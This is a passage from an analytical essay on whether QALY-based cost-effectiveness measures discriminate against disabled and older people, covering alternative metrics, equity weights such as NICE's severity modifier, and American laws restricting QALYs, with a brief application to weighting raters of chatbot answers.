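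The choice of diseases matters more. In all three, treatment can relieve or slow the disease that causes the disability, so the more disabled patients often have more to gain. The double jeopardy argument is about people whose disability will remain after their lives have been saved. A low cost per QALY is also an imperfect sign of fair treatment, since it may reflect savings on hospital care rather than a large gain for the patient. Eleven analyses of three diseases are good evidence against the claim that QALYs always disadvantage disabled people, but they provide little evidence about paraplegia, blindness or inherited muscle disease.

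Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that gradually destroys the muscles, is a much harder test. No treatment restores the ability to walk once a child has lost it. *Discriminatory Properties of the Quality-Adjusted Life Year Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2024) used an existing model of the disease to calculate the highest price at which a hypothetical drug would be cost-effective. The drug delayed progression and death equally for five-year-olds who could walk and 13-year-olds who no longer could. With a QALY valued at $150,000 or more, the highest acceptable price was 98% lower for the older children. At $100,000 or less, the drug was not cost-effective for them even if it was free and stopped the disease indefinitely.

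A free drug can fail the test because people who live longer need care for longer. The highest acceptable price is

(value of a QALY × QALYs gained) − other extra costs.

Suppose that care costs $50,000 a year and a QALY is worth $100,000. If a drug adds a year of life at a weight of 0.7, the maximum acceptable price for the drug is $70,000 − $50,000 = $20,000. At a weight of 0.4, it is $40,000 − $50,000 = −$10,000. If a QALY is worth $150,000, the maximum is $55,000 at a weight of 0.7 and $10,000 at a weight of 0.4. That is a fall of 82%, although the QALYs gained fall by only 43%.

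The Duchenne result therefore comes from the costs of care as well as the low weight. A health service could leave out the care costs of added years, which would shrink the gap without changing the QALY. The two groups also differed in age. The study used a disease and drug chosen to test whether the theoretical problem could be serious, and showed that it could. It doesn't show how many real drugs are affected. Ma and colleagues' count doesn't show this either, because an average over arthritis and diabetes can hide a serious problem for children with Duchenne.

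### How the public judges such decisions

Members of the public strongly dislike these decisions when they read about them. Albertsen, Hallsson and Nielsen (2025), in *The Moral Justifications of Disability Discrimination in Health Care Allocation*, gave 1,100 people in the UK a story about two men, Adam and Bob, who equally need cataract surgery. Bob also has arthritis, and the hospital treats only Adam because treating Bob is less cost-effective. Respondents then answered six questions about how wrong the decision was, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

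Some respondents read an additional reason for the decision. Each reason came from the philosophical literature, and the researchers expected at least one to soften the condemnation.

| Reason emphasised | Average wrongness (1–7) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.81 |
| Lower quality of life | 5.74 |
| Lower economic productivity | 5.70 |
| Treatment less effective | 5.62 |
| Shorter expected lifespan | 5.55 |
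| Treatment more expensive | 5.52 |

The differences were small enough to be due to chance, so the experiment does not clearly support the idea that the public finds lifespan a better reason than quality of life. Nielsen, a co-author, defends that distinction elsewhere.

The results may depend more on this story than on QALYs. Scores were so high in every group that any effect of the reasons would have been hard to detect, as the researchers acknowledge. Everyone had also read that arthritis shortens life, reduces its quality and makes work harder to find, so the groups differed only in which reason the story stressed. Cataract surgery is also cheap, and the story doesn't mention anyone who would go without treatment if the hospital treated both men.

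The example is also an odd illustration of the formula. If better sight raises both men's weights by 0.1, as a simple additive value set could imply, Bob and Adam gain the same number of QALYs for every year they live. Bob would gain fewer in total only because his life expectancy is shorter. Respondents were therefore condemning a decision that the QALY's quality-of-life weights may not support.

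Other studies asked about saving lives. In one, described in *QALYs and ambulatory status*, 251 Americans considered it equally important to save people who already had paraplegia and people who could return to perfect health. This fits the think-aloud interviews by Damschroder and colleagues, in which people mentioned equality far more often when choosing whom to save than when valuing their own health. But some surveys find support for treating those who would gain the most, and in a survey of 958 people in France, respondents cared much more about large gains in life expectancy than about quality of life.

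### Three repaired measures

Health economists have tried to change the formula so that an added year counts equally for everyone. The best-known attempt is the equal value of life years gained, which the Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), an American organisation that assesses drugs, reports alongside the QALY. In its simplest form, it replaces the patient's weight in the first term with 1:

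ΔEVL = Σ [(S − s) × 1 + s × (Q − q)].

In practice, ICER uses about 0.85, the average health of the American population, instead of 1. Either way, an added year has the same weight for every patient. Improvements in health still count, but only during the years that patients would have lived anyway.

A second measure, health years in total, restores them by multiplying the change in quality by survival with the new treatment:

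ΔHYT = Σ [(S − s) × 1 + S × (Q − q)].

Suppose a drug lengthens a patient's life from one year to five and raises the weight of each year from 0.4 to 0.6. The QALY gain is 5 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.4 = 2.6. The equal-value measure gives 4 + 1 × 0.2 = 4.2, and health years in total gives 4 + 5 × 0.2 = 5. Both repaired measures give the same result as the ordinary QALY when a new treatment does not prolong life.

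The third, generalised risk-adjusted cost-effectiveness (GRACE), starts from a model of what a person would pay for better health. It replaces each weight Q with W(Q), the utility a person gets from that level of health, and divides by the utility of the person's health before the illness, Q₀:

ΔGRACE = Σ [(S − s) × W(Q)/W(Q₀) + s × (W(Q) − W(q))/W(Q₀)].

In this model, a permanent disability lowers the utility a person gets from an added year. It also lowers the utility they get from spending money on other things, which makes them willing to give up more money for the year. These two effects cancel out if W has the shape known as constant relative risk aversion and the disability lowers health by the same percentage before and after the illness.

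Lakdawalla and Doctor compare the measures in an example with two periods. Everyone is alive in the first period. In the second, the chance of being alive is 0.1 with existing care and 1 with the new treatment. People without a prior disability have a weight of 1 before the illness and 0.8 afterwards. For people with a prior disability, the weights are 0.5 and 0.4. The treatment does not change these weights.

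| Measure | Without prior disability | With prior disability |
|---|---|---|
| QALYs | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Equal value of life years gained | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Health years in total | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| GRACE | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The QALY figures are 0.9 × 0.8 and 0.9 × 0.4. The next two measures count the 0.9 of a year in full. For GRACE, the researchers used W(Q) = Q^(1−ρ)/(1−ρ) and set ρ at 0.2822 based on a study of people's attitudes to health risks. Health after the illness is 80% of its earlier level in both groups, so both get 0.9 × 0.8^0.7178 = 0.77.

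The example satisfies GRACE's conditions because its designers chose numbers that would. If disability instead takes 0.2 off a person's health both before and after the illness, the illness takes the disabled group from 0.8 to 0.6. The ratio is then 0.75 instead of 0.8, and GRACE values the treatment at about 0.73 for disabled people and 0.77 for everyone else. Lakdawalla and Doctor point out this weakness themselves. It is serious because the simplest EQ-5D formulas subtract a fixed amount for each problem, which is the pattern that leads GRACE to value treatment unequally.

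Dividing by a person's earlier health also produces very large numbers for people whose health was very poor. With the same W, an added year in full health counts as 1 for someone who was healthy before the illness, 1.6 for someone who started at 0.5 and 8.6 for someone who started at 0.05. The method cannot handle weights below zero.

### What equal value costs

GRACE does avoid some contradictions that affect the other two measures. In one of Lakdawalla and Doctor's examples, existing care keeps 10% of patients alive in each of three periods. Drug Y keeps 90% alive, with weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 1. Drug Z keeps 99% alive, but with a weight of 0.5 in the second period. When each drug is compared with existing care, the equal-value measure gives Y 2.61 and Z 2.84, so Z looks better. When Z is compared directly with Y, it gets −0.09, so Y looks better. This happens because the measure multiplies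 changes in quality by survival with the comparator. More patients survive with Y than with existing care, so Z's bad second period counts for more when Y is the comparator. Health years in total produces a similar reversal.

Other contradictions in the same paper come from the switch back to ordinary QALYs. Improving survival under the existing treatment can make a rival drug look better, sometimes only for patients in very poor health. The effect in the paper's example is tiny (from −0.0043 to 0.0015) and depends on two treatments having almost the same total survival. The reversal between Y and Z is more worrying in practice, because standard treatments change often.

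Lakdawalla developed GRACE with the economist Charles Phelps, so the paper compares its first author's own method with two rivals. Anyone can check its proofs, but the choice of tests is more open to question. Ordinary QALYs also pass every consistency test and fail only the equal-treatment test, which GRACE passes only under assumptions that data may contradict. The authors argue that analysts may keep those assumptions anyway for the sake of equity. If analysts do so, GRACE achieves equality partly by stipulation, which the authors criticise in the equal-value measure.

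The equal-value principle has a deeper problem that changing the formula can't fix. Hasman and Østerdal proved in 2004 that a ranking based on the principle must sometimes violate the Pareto principle, as QALYs based on person trade-offs generally do. Suppose everyone who catches a fatal illness can have either ten more years at a weight of 0.5 or eight more years in full health. They would all choose the eight healthy years, which are worth 8 QALYs against 5. But if each added year counts as 1 regardless of its quality, the first treatment scores 10 against 8 and ranks higher, even though everyone prefers the second.

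Moreno-Ternero and Østerdal showed that applying the principle without exceptions, combined with standard assumptions about social preferences, leads to maximising life expectancy with no regard to quality of life. Zero years of life are worth the same whatever their quality would have been. If each added year is also worth the same whatever its quality, then 20 years in agony are worth as much as 20 healthy years, and a painkiller has no value. A narrower principle, which gives equal value only to people with the same quality of life, avoids this result. But it would let a health service value disabled people's added years less, which the repair was meant to prevent.

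ICER's defence is that it publishes the equal-value measure alongside the QALY, not in place of it, so that a committee can see when a drug looks like poor value only because its patients' added years have a low weight. *QALYs and ambulatory status* also recommends the measure as a supplement. If the measure is used only to flag such cases, it doesn't need to rank every treatment consistently, and in the Duchenne case it would show how much the low weight contributed to the result. The committee still has to decide what to do when the two figures conflict.

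Harris's distinction suggests that, in those cases, the health service could use QALYs to choose a treatment for a given patient and count years of life equally when choosing between patients. Beckstead and Ord, in *Bubbles under the wallpaper*, show that this combination can also go wrong. Alice and Beth are both 20 and will die without treatment, and the hospital can treat only one of them. Alice would live 45 years but be blind. Beth can have either 60 years blind or 35 years with her sight, and after careful thought she prefers the 35.

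Giving Alice her 45 years rather than giving Beth 60 would favour the smaller benefit. Giving Beth 60 years when she prefers 35 would override her choice and help nobody. Giving Beth 35 years rather than giving Alice 45 would favour Beth only because she would be able to see. A hospital that wants to avoid all three has to rank Beth's 60 years above Alice's 45, Alice's 45 above Beth's 35, and Beth's 35 above Beth's 60, which is circular.

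The circle would lead to strange behaviour. With all three options available, a doctor chooses to treat Beth, because she could gain the most years, and prepares the drug that would save her sight. Then the vial of the 60-year treatment breaks. The doctor wasn't going to use it, but without it Alice has the most years to gain, so the doctor treats Alice instead.

Harris could escape this argument by rejecting its first step and giving Alice and Beth equal chances, since both want to live. Beckstead and Ord think that a difference of 15 years is too large to ignore, and that ignoring it would defeat the purpose of setting priorities. They conclude that the QALY is more plausible than its critics suppose, because every alternative has a comparable fault. Their argument does not rely on the public's opinion of blindness, since Beth makes the comparison herself. But a health service could still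 decide that treating blind people as less worth saving is the worst of these faults, and accept some inconsistency to avoid it.

### Influence weights that follow capacity to benefit

Weighting raters by their stakes would also give more influence to those with greater capacity to benefit. If a developer measured stakes in QALYs, disabled people would have more influence over some answers and less over others. Advice that raises one person's quality weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and another's from 0.9 to 0.95 would give the first person four times the influence of the second. Advice that adds a year to both lives would give a person at 0.4 less than half the influence of a person at 0.95.

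Fire safety advice shows how the second case could cause harm. Suppose residents of a large housing complex ask a chatbot what to do when the fire alarm sounds. Answer A starts by telling them to take the stairs, while answer B starts by explaining how to reach a refuge point and call for help. Of 100 residents who rate the answers, 60 use wheelchairs and prefer B, and 40 can walk and prefer A. Each group would lose the same number of years of life, on average, if the chatbot opened with the wrong advice.

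An unweighted count favors B by 60 to 40. If the residents in wheelchairs have a health-state weight of 0.4 and the others have a weight of 1, QALY weighting gives B 24 and A 40. The chatbot would then put the stairs first, although more people would die. Counting everyone's years of life equally puts B first again. But the developer would need a different rule for answers that trade length of life against quality, and would face Beckstead and Ord's problem wherever both rules applied.

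Capacity to benefit also depends on what the chatbot can already do. If the system barely understands a person's speech, they may get little from either of two answers, so the difference between the answers is small and the person's measured stake is low. A low influence weight would then give the developer less reason to improve the system for that person, whose stake would stay low. In the Duchenne model, likewise, a drug counts for less when no treatment can restore what the patient has lost. For AI, at least, the limit may be temporary, and a developer could avoid this cycle by measuring the stake against what a better system would offer.

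## Weights added on purpose: age, severity and income

Governments and health agencies have sometimes measured people's gains and then deliberately multiplied those of one group. These multipliers, known as equity weights, are the closest precedents for giving some raters more influence than others. Officials have tried them for age, severe illness and low income, but most of the attempts did not last.

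### A year at 25 and a year at 70

For its first two decades, the DALY counted a year of life differently depending on the person's age in that year. *The Global Burden of Disease concept*, a chapter of a World Health Organization (WHO) guide, gives the standard formula:

weight at age x = C × x × e^(−βx), with C = 0.1658 and β = 0.04.

The weight is zero at birth, peaks at 1.52 at age 25 (1/β) and falls to 0.71 at age 70. It is above 1 from about age 9 to 55. Ten years of healthy life lost between 25 and 35 therefore count as 14.9 years. Ten years lost between 70 and 80 count as 6.2, and the first ten years of life count as 6.4.

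Age weights alone do not make a baby's death a small loss, because she also loses the years that count most. By WHO's standard tables, a newborn girl who dies loses 82.5 years and a woman of 25 loses about 58. Age weighting raises these figures to 87 and 60. But the DALY also discounted future years at 3% a year, and the two adjustments together gave 33.1 for the baby and 32.8 for the woman, removing almost all of the original 24-year difference.

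Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, explained the shape of the curve by noting that the young and the elderly depend on adults. When a woman of 25 is ill, her children and parents may suffer too. Giving her health extra weight for this reason does not imply that she matters more than her mother, because the extra weight reflects other people's welfare. An AI developer could similarly argue that nurses' choices should count extra, with the extra weight representing the stakes of patients who depend on the advice nurses receive.

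Age is a crude sign of who depends on whom. Some 25-year-olds look after nobody, and some 70-year-olds are raising grandchildren. If having dependents justifies extra weight, parents should also count for more than childless people of the same age, but the DALY never weighted them that way.

Defenders of age weights had two other arguments. Surveys suggested that the public cares more about years in young adulthood, although the WHO guide concedes that the studies did not all agree on the direction or size of the preference. Murray and Arnab Acharya argued in 1997 that age weights treat people fairly because everyone potentially lives through every age. That is a good reply to someone who compares age weights with weights for race or sex. It works less well for a child who is ill from birth and dies at eight, because her years of illness count for little and she never reaches the ages that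 count for more.

Sudhir Anand and Kara Hanson rejected both age weighting and discounting as unacceptable in *Disability-Adjusted Life Years* (1997). They also argued that measuring the burden of disease and deciding how to spend money are separate tasks that need different information. The WHO guide calls age weights the most controversial value choice in the DALY. Its authors gave analysts a way to avoid them, through a constant K that mixes the age weight with an equal weight:

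weight used = K × (age weight) + (1 − K).

Setting K to 0 counts every year equally. Some national studies dropped the age weights but kept the discounting, and WHO began publishing figures without age weights alongside its standard ones.

The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments. Anand and Reddy (2019), in *The Construction of the DALY*, write that this was "in response, it seems," to Anand and Hanson's criticisms. Anand co-wrote both papers, so he is guessing about his own influence, but the changes match what he and Hanson had asked for.

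Some judgements about whose years count remained after the multiplier was removed. The 1990 study assumed a life expectancy of 82.5 years for women and 80 for men, whereas the 2010 study used 86 for both. Its researchers argued that society should not have lower aspirations for men's health. Anand and Reddy object that women live longer partly for biological reasons, so a woman who dies at 40 loses more years than a man who dies at that age, and using one figure for both understates her loss.

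They also describe a wheelchair user with a disability weight of ½ who dies of tuberculosis at 40. The DALY assumes she would have spent her remaining years in perfect health, so her death counts as much as anyone else's. Anand and Reddy think the designers overlooked the question. Either way, the DALY has long valued disabled people's lost years equally, whereas ICER had to supplement the QALY with a second measure to do so.

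### Extra weight for severe illness

NICE's severity multiplier, which it calls the severity modifier, depends on how much health patients lose under existing care. Let E be the QALYs that people of the same age and sex can expect over the rest of their lives, and P the QALYs that patients can expect with existing care, both discounted. Then

absolute shortfall = E − P

proportional shortfall = (E − P) / E.

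OHE sets out the cut-offs. If the two shortfalls point to different multipliers, NICE uses the higher one.

| Multiplier | Absolute shortfall | Proportional shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 12 QALYs | Less than 0.85 |
| 1.2 | 12 to 18 QALYs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| 1.7 | At least 18 QALYs | At least 0.95 |

Multiplying the QALYs by 1.7 has the same effect as raising the price limit by 70%. A medicine that NICE would normally accept at up to £35,000 per QALY could cost up to £59,500 per QALY.

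Age is not part of the formula, but it affects the result. A child who could expect 24.5 QALYs without an illness and 12 with it loses 12.5, about half of their future health, and qualifies for the 1.2 multiplier. An older patient who could expect 9 QALYs and has only 2 left loses 78% but gets no extra weight. Wailoo, Bell Gorrod and colleagues, in *The NICE experience of designing and utilising severity weights*, analysed 555 NICE decisions from 2009 to 2024. They calculate that from about age 62 people can expect fewer than 12 discounted QALYs, so they can hardly ever qualify through the absolute shortfall. In the decisions before 2022, the absolute shortfall exceeded 18 QALYs only where patients were under 20. The proportional test partly makes up for this, and it most often produced an extra weight for patients aged 40 to 65.

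Until January 2022, NICE had a narrower rule for the end of life. It gave a weight of about 1.7 to treatments that added at least three months for patients with less than 24 months to live. Nearly all the qualifying decisions concerned patients over 40, many of them with cancer.

Extra spending on these patients took money from others. According to *NICE's new methods*, drugs recommended under the rule between 2009 and 2011 gave cancer patients an estimated 12,401 QALYs a year, while the same money would have given other patients between 18,330 and 27,496. Weighting the cancer patients' QALYs by 1.7 gives about 21,100, which is within that range. So even someone who accepted the weight could not be sure the rule did more good than harm.

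When NICE replaced the rule, it chose the new cut-offs and multipliers to keep the average weight per decision about the same. The average would have been 1.116 in the older decisions and was 1.125 in the 91 decisions made under the new system. This kept the change affordable, but only roughly, because NICE treated every decision as equally expensive. NICE therefore set the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 to fit the old rule's budget, not by measuring how much extra weight the public thinks severe illness should get.

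The change still moved priority between patients. Of the older decisions that met the end-of-life criteria, 20% would have kept a weight of 1.7, about 72% would have dropped to 1.2 and the rest would have lost all extra weight. A quarter of the other decisions would have gained extra weight. Fixed cut-offs also make small differences matter. Wailoo and colleagues found one recent decision, on a drug combination for lung cancer, that would probably have qualified under the old rule but narrowly missed the 0.85 cut-off and received no extra weight.

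Drug companies have complained that NICE applies the multiplier too rarely. In the recent decisions, 35% received extra weight, about what NICE had planned. Four of the six researchers who reported this figure work for NICE, but they could see confidential figures that the companies' critics could not. In *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals*, staff of the consultancy Lumanity searched the published guidance and found that companies had claimed the multiplier in only 38 of 280 appraisals. That result is hard to compare with the 35%, because Wailoo and colleagues left out decisions for which no shortfall could be calculated. Lumanity also found that the independent groups who check companies' evidence disagreed with the claim in 15 of 41 cases. Because the multiplier can add up to 70% to the price, companies have a strong reason to argue that their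 patients are badly off.

### Does the public agree with the multiplier?

The end-of-life rule had weak support. OHE reports that British studies typically found no public preference for giving extra weight to patients near death. There is better evidence of support for weighting by severity. For *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, Hayes, Radu and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of the public in England and Wales, using person trade-offs between health gains for more and less severely ill patients. A respondent who valued 100 gains for the severely ill as much as 150 for people who had lost a fifth of their future health would give the severely ill a weight of 1.5. OHE's *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* concludes that the public would start giving priority at lower levels of severity than NICE does.

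Two of the six researchers worked for the drug industry's trade body, whose members would sell more medicines at higher prices if NICE lowered the cut-offs. This is a reason to want a second survey, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. The answers may also depend on what people know about health budgets. Few participants in a public dialogue held for NICE realised at first that money for a new treatment comes out of other services, and learning this changed their views considerably. Some preferred to help more people with common, milder conditions.

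In NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), staff asked the board to keep the multiplier unchanged and approve more research. NICE and the health department have since commissioned a larger survey that could inform the weights (NICE, *Questions from the public*, 2026). The multiplier remains in use. Wailoo's *A guide to calculating burden of illness for NICE Evaluations* (2024) sets out the calculation for companies, and NICE's advisers updated it in September 2026. *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*, by Gentilini, Hawksworth and colleagues, most of them NICE staff, examines whether the multiplier could also apply to NICE's advice to doctors.

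### Older lives and lower incomes in American regulation

American agencies use cost-benefit analysis to judge regulations, and they value safety by what people would pay for it. If 100,000 people would each pay $37 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, they would together pay $3.7 million to prevent one expected death.

In its analysis of Clear Skies, a proposed law on air pollution from power stations, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave every death the same value in its main estimates. An alternative set of estimates used $3.7 million for people under 70 and 37% less, about $2.3 million, for people over 70. The discount came from 1980s British survey research on road safety. Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and in May 2003 the head of the EPA, Christine Todd Whitman, announced that the agency would stop using it. That September, the Office of Management and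 Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations, told agencies in guidance known as Circular A-4 not to adjust the value of preventing a death for the person's age, because the evidence was mixed. Older people have fewer years to protect, but they also have less reason to save money, so they may pay as much for safety as younger people do.

Measures that count years of life give older people's deaths even less weight than the EPA did. In WHO's tables for the early DALY, a woman of about 76 could expect to live another 12 years and a woman of about 38 another 46. Even with no age weights or discounting, the older woman's death counts 74% less than the younger woman's, twice the EPA reduction that caused the outcry. Health economists have nevertheless counted years of life for decades. The public may object less to this than to a multiplier that explicitly lowers the value of an old person's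 life, although the two can have much the same effect.

Income weights reached American guidance 20 years later. Cost-benefit analysis normally counts a dollar the same whoever receives it, although an extra $100 makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. The November 2023 revision of Circular A-4 allowed agencies to add an analysis that multiplied each group's gains and losses by

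weight = (median income / group's income)^1.4.

The exponent, called an elasticity, measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as income rises. With an exponent of 1.4, a household on half the median income gets a weight of 2^1.4, or about 2.6, and one on twice the median gets 0.38. A regulation that gives the poorer household $60 and costs the richer one $100 produces a net loss of $40 in an ordinary analysis. After weighting, the gain counts as $158 and the loss as $38, so the regulation produces a net gain of $120.

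Income weights come closer than the other cases to weighting people by their stakes. They convert dollars into a rough common unit of welfare, on the assumption that money does more for poor people's welfare, not that poor people matter more. But the weights are sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of 1, a dollar to the household on half the median income would count twice as much as a dollar to a household on the median, and with an exponent of 2 it would count four times as much. Many economists argue that taxes and benefits can help poor people more cheaply than regulations chosen for their effects on income.

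The weights had little time to influence regulations. The revised circular applied to newly proposed regulations from March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, which calls for agencies to describe effects on different groups separately and offers no income weights. The 2003 version also contains the instruction not to discount older lives. The order covered the whole revision, including its new discount rate, so it was not a specific judgment on weighting by income.

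### Which weights lasted

| Weight | Whom it favoured | How officials set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALY age weights | People aged about 9 to 55 | Researchers chose a published formula | Dropped in 2010 after about 17 years |
| End-of-life rule | Patients with under two years to live | NICE published criteria | Replaced in 2022 after about 13 years |
| Severity multiplier | Patients who lose the most health | NICE reviewed its methods and consulted the public | Still in use |
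| EPA age discount | People under 70 | The agency used it in alternative estimates | Withdrawn in 2003 |
| Income weights | People on low incomes | OMB sought public comments and expert reviews | Revoked after less than 15 months |

Favouring the worse off seems to help a weight survive but does not guarantee it. NICE has given extra priority to very ill patients under various rules since about 2009, but income weights, which also favoured the worse off, disappeared quickly. It can also be unclear who is worse off. A man who dies at 30 has had much less life than one who dies at 75, so a supporter of the EPA's discount could say that it favoured the worse off.

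People may also accept a weight more easily if it follows a condition that anyone might someday have. People who are healthy today can see NICE's multiplier as insurance against severe illness. Age weights do not fit this explanation well, because almost everyone hopes to grow old, yet people objected to them on behalf of the old. The difference may be that people lose priority as they grow old but gain it if they become severely ill.

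The economist Vallejo-Torres points out that the severity multiplier followed an extensive review of methods and public deliberation. The income weights also followed a careful procedure, but a new president was able to remove them by order. A choice can also last without a documented procedure. The DALY's researchers justified using one life expectancy for men and women by citing a consensus at a meeting on ethical choices. Anand and Reddy could find no record of the arguments made there, but later versions of the study kept the change. These are only five cases, and whether a weight lasted may depend as much on the politics of the decision as on the weight's design.

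NICE's multiplier is also small, and NICE designed it so that the total bill would hardly change. In the painkiller example, patients' choices had to count 4.75 times as much as casual users' for the patients' preferred answer to win. With a multiplier of 1.7, that answer would lose by about 579 weighted choices to 457. The American income formula gives a weight of 4.75 only to households with about a third of the median income.

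## Why health metrics were banned in some places and kept in others

American law restricts the use of QALYs in several public programmes, whereas England uses them to decide which medicines its health service should fund. Disabled people have raised much the same objection in both countries, so the objection alone cannot explain why the laws differ. The American restrictions go back to a dispute over a list that Oregon drew up in 1990.

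### Oregon's ranked list

Medicaid is the health programme for people on low incomes that American states run jointly with the federal government. In the late 1980s it covered only some of Oregon's poor residents. The state legislature decided in 1989 to cover everyone below the federal poverty line and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A commission would rank the treatments, and the legislature would fund as many as it could afford, starting from the top.

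For its first list, the commission ranked about 1,600 combinations of a condition and a treatment. Doctors estimated what each treatment achieved, and about 1,000 residents rated states of health in a telephone survey. The commission then calculated

cost of treatment / (improvement in health-state weight × years the improvement lasts),

which is a cost per QALY, and gave the lowest figures the highest priority.

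The results embarrassed the commission. *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991), by the physician David Hadorn, showed that capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill the woman. Capping a tooth cost about $38 and raised the patient's quality-of-life weight by 0.08 for four years, a gain of 0.32 QALYs. The surgery cost $4,015 and raised the weight by 0.71 for 48 years, a gain of 34 QALYs. Both came to just under $120 per QALY. On these figures, capping a little over 100 teeth does as much good as one life-saving operation, and many people would reject that conclusion even if the figures were right.

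For its second list, in 1991, the commission gave up the formula and sorted treatments into 17 categories, such as those that prevent death and lead to full recovery. It ranked the categories by its own judgement, then moved individual treatments that seemed out of place. Cost hardly affected the ranking any more. The legislature agreed to fund the first 587 of the new list's 709 entries.

Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way. In August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) refused, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. HHS objected that the ranking still drew on the telephone survey, whose answers reflected a belief that life with a disability is worth less. Oregon removed the survey answers and relied more on each treatment's chance of preventing death. HHS approved the plan in March 1993, under a new president, on condition that Oregon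 also stop considering whether a treatment would leave patients free of symptoms. The programme opened in 1994 and covered 565 of the 696 treatments then on the list.

HHS thus allowed a state to refuse treatments openly according to a ranked list. It objected to the quality-of-life data, which by 1992 had little effect on the list's order. No court ruled on the question, so Oregon's case shows only how one department interpreted the law.

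### What Congress prohibited

Congress first restricted the use of QALYs in the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act created an institute to fund research comparing treatments, and opponents feared that the government would use the research to ration care. Section 1182 bars the institute from using a cost per QALY as a threshold to decide which care is cost-effective or recommended. It also bars Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, from using such a threshold to decide what to cover or how much to pay. Both bans extend to any similar measure that "discounts the value of a life because of an individual's disability".

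The section does not stop anyone from calculating QALYs. It also left out Medicaid and the veterans' health system, which could keep using them.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which let Medicare negotiate the prices of some drugs, added a broader test. Officials may consider how well a drug works compared with its alternatives, but they may not use evidence in a way that treats extending the lives of elderly, disabled or terminally ill people as "of lower value" than extending other people's lives.

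Suppose a drug gives one more year of life to a patient whose health-state weight is 0.4. An ordinary QALY calculation counts that year as 0.4, compared with 1 for a patient in full health. An official who set a lower price for that reason would fail the test. The test does not mention improvements in quality of life, so if another drug raises the patient's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 for a year, officials can still count the gain as 0.2.

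The wording is harder to apply to age. If an analyst uses the early DALY's life expectancies and counts every year equally, a cure gets about a quarter as much credit for saving a woman of 76 as for saving a woman of 38. The wording could refer to the value of each year, which is the same for both women, or to the value of survival, which is lower for the older woman.

Giving extra weight to the worst-off would not necessarily make QALYs pass the test. If NICE's largest severity multiplier, 1.7, were applied to an added year with a weight of 0.5, that year would count as 0.85, still less than a year in full health.

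### The 2019 report and ICER's reply

Between the two Acts, QALYs gained influence in the United States outside government. In 2018 CVS Caremark, which manages drug benefits for insurers and employers, used ICER's analyses to offer its clients plans that could exclude new drugs costing more than $100,000 per QALY.

The National Council on Disability's *Quality-Adjusted Life Years and the Devaluation of Life with Disability* (2019) devotes a chapter to that decision. The Council, an independent federal agency that advises the President and Congress, urged Congress to ban QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid. It also asked HHS to tell state Medicaid agencies not to base payment decisions on research that uses QALYs.

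The Council based its case on interviews, arguments by Harris and other bioethicists, and the difficulty patients have getting drugs in countries that use QALYs more. It wrote that this was enough evidence "to warrant concern", a more cautious conclusion than its recommendations suggest. A refusal abroad is weak evidence of discrimination. NICE may turn down a drug for a rare disease because the manufacturer charges too much for a small benefit. In that case it would also turn down a drug for a common disease at the same cost per QALY. To show that the health-state weights caused the refusal, the Council would have to recalculate the decision without them.

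The Council produced the report through an agreement with the Disability Rights Education and Defense Fund (DREDF), a legal advocacy group, and staff of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network contributed to it. Both organisations oppose QALYs, so the report and the campaign against QALYs are not independent sources of evidence. Their involvement does not make the report's arguments wrong, and a report on how disabled people are treated would have been worse without disabled people's organisations.

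In the report, the Council argued that care relieving the suffering of dying patients earns few QALYs because the patients have little time left. If such care raises a patient's quality-of-life weight from 0.3 to 0.6 for her last six months, the gain is 0.15 QALYs. At $100,000 per QALY, that would justify spending an extra $15,000. Steve Pearson, ICER's president, told the Council that QALYs were designed to capture this kind of improvement, and that an ICER analysis had found that palliative care outside hospital saves money. Both could be right, because palliative care compares well with an expensive hospital stay but may do badly against treatments that help younger patients for decades.

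ICER replied the day the report appeared. It agreed that nobody should use cost-effectiveness analysis to discriminate against disabled people, but accused the Council of misrepresenting health economics and the history of the QALY. It argued mainly that without the metric, drug companies would charge whatever they liked, insurers would respond by making treatments harder to get, and disabled people would suffer more than most because they often need more care.

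An insurer can limit a treatment without openly refusing it, by charging patients a large share of the price or requiring them to try cheaper drugs first. Patients cannot easily challenge a decision if they do not know how the insurer reached it. The Council's findings partly support ICER, since the Council reported that insurers probably use QALYs internally and reveal little about how they do so. The Council also conceded that no single alternative does everything that QALYs do.

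Patients For Affordable Drugs (2023) gave HHS a similar argument from a patient's point of view. The author has an incurable blood cancer, and the three main drugs keeping them alive have a combined list price of more than $960,000 a year. The author cannot tell whether those prices are fair, because the United States has no public process for assessing them.

These arguments show that banning QALYs does not end rationing, but not that disabled people fare worse when rationing is hidden. Testing that would require comparing disabled patients' access to treatment under insurers that use QALYs and insurers that do not, which is difficult because insurers are secretive.

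### The 2024 rule and its survival

HHS went further than Congress in *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024). The rule implements Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which forbids disability discrimination by hospitals, health plans, state Medicaid programmes and other organisations that receive federal money.

*Value assessment methods* (2024), a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, does not mention QALYs. An organisation breaks the rule only if it uses a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability" to deny disabled people a service or give them an unequal opportunity to benefit. A university could still calculate QALYs for a research paper. An insurer could still refuse a drug simply because it costs too much, the kind of decision ICER warned about.

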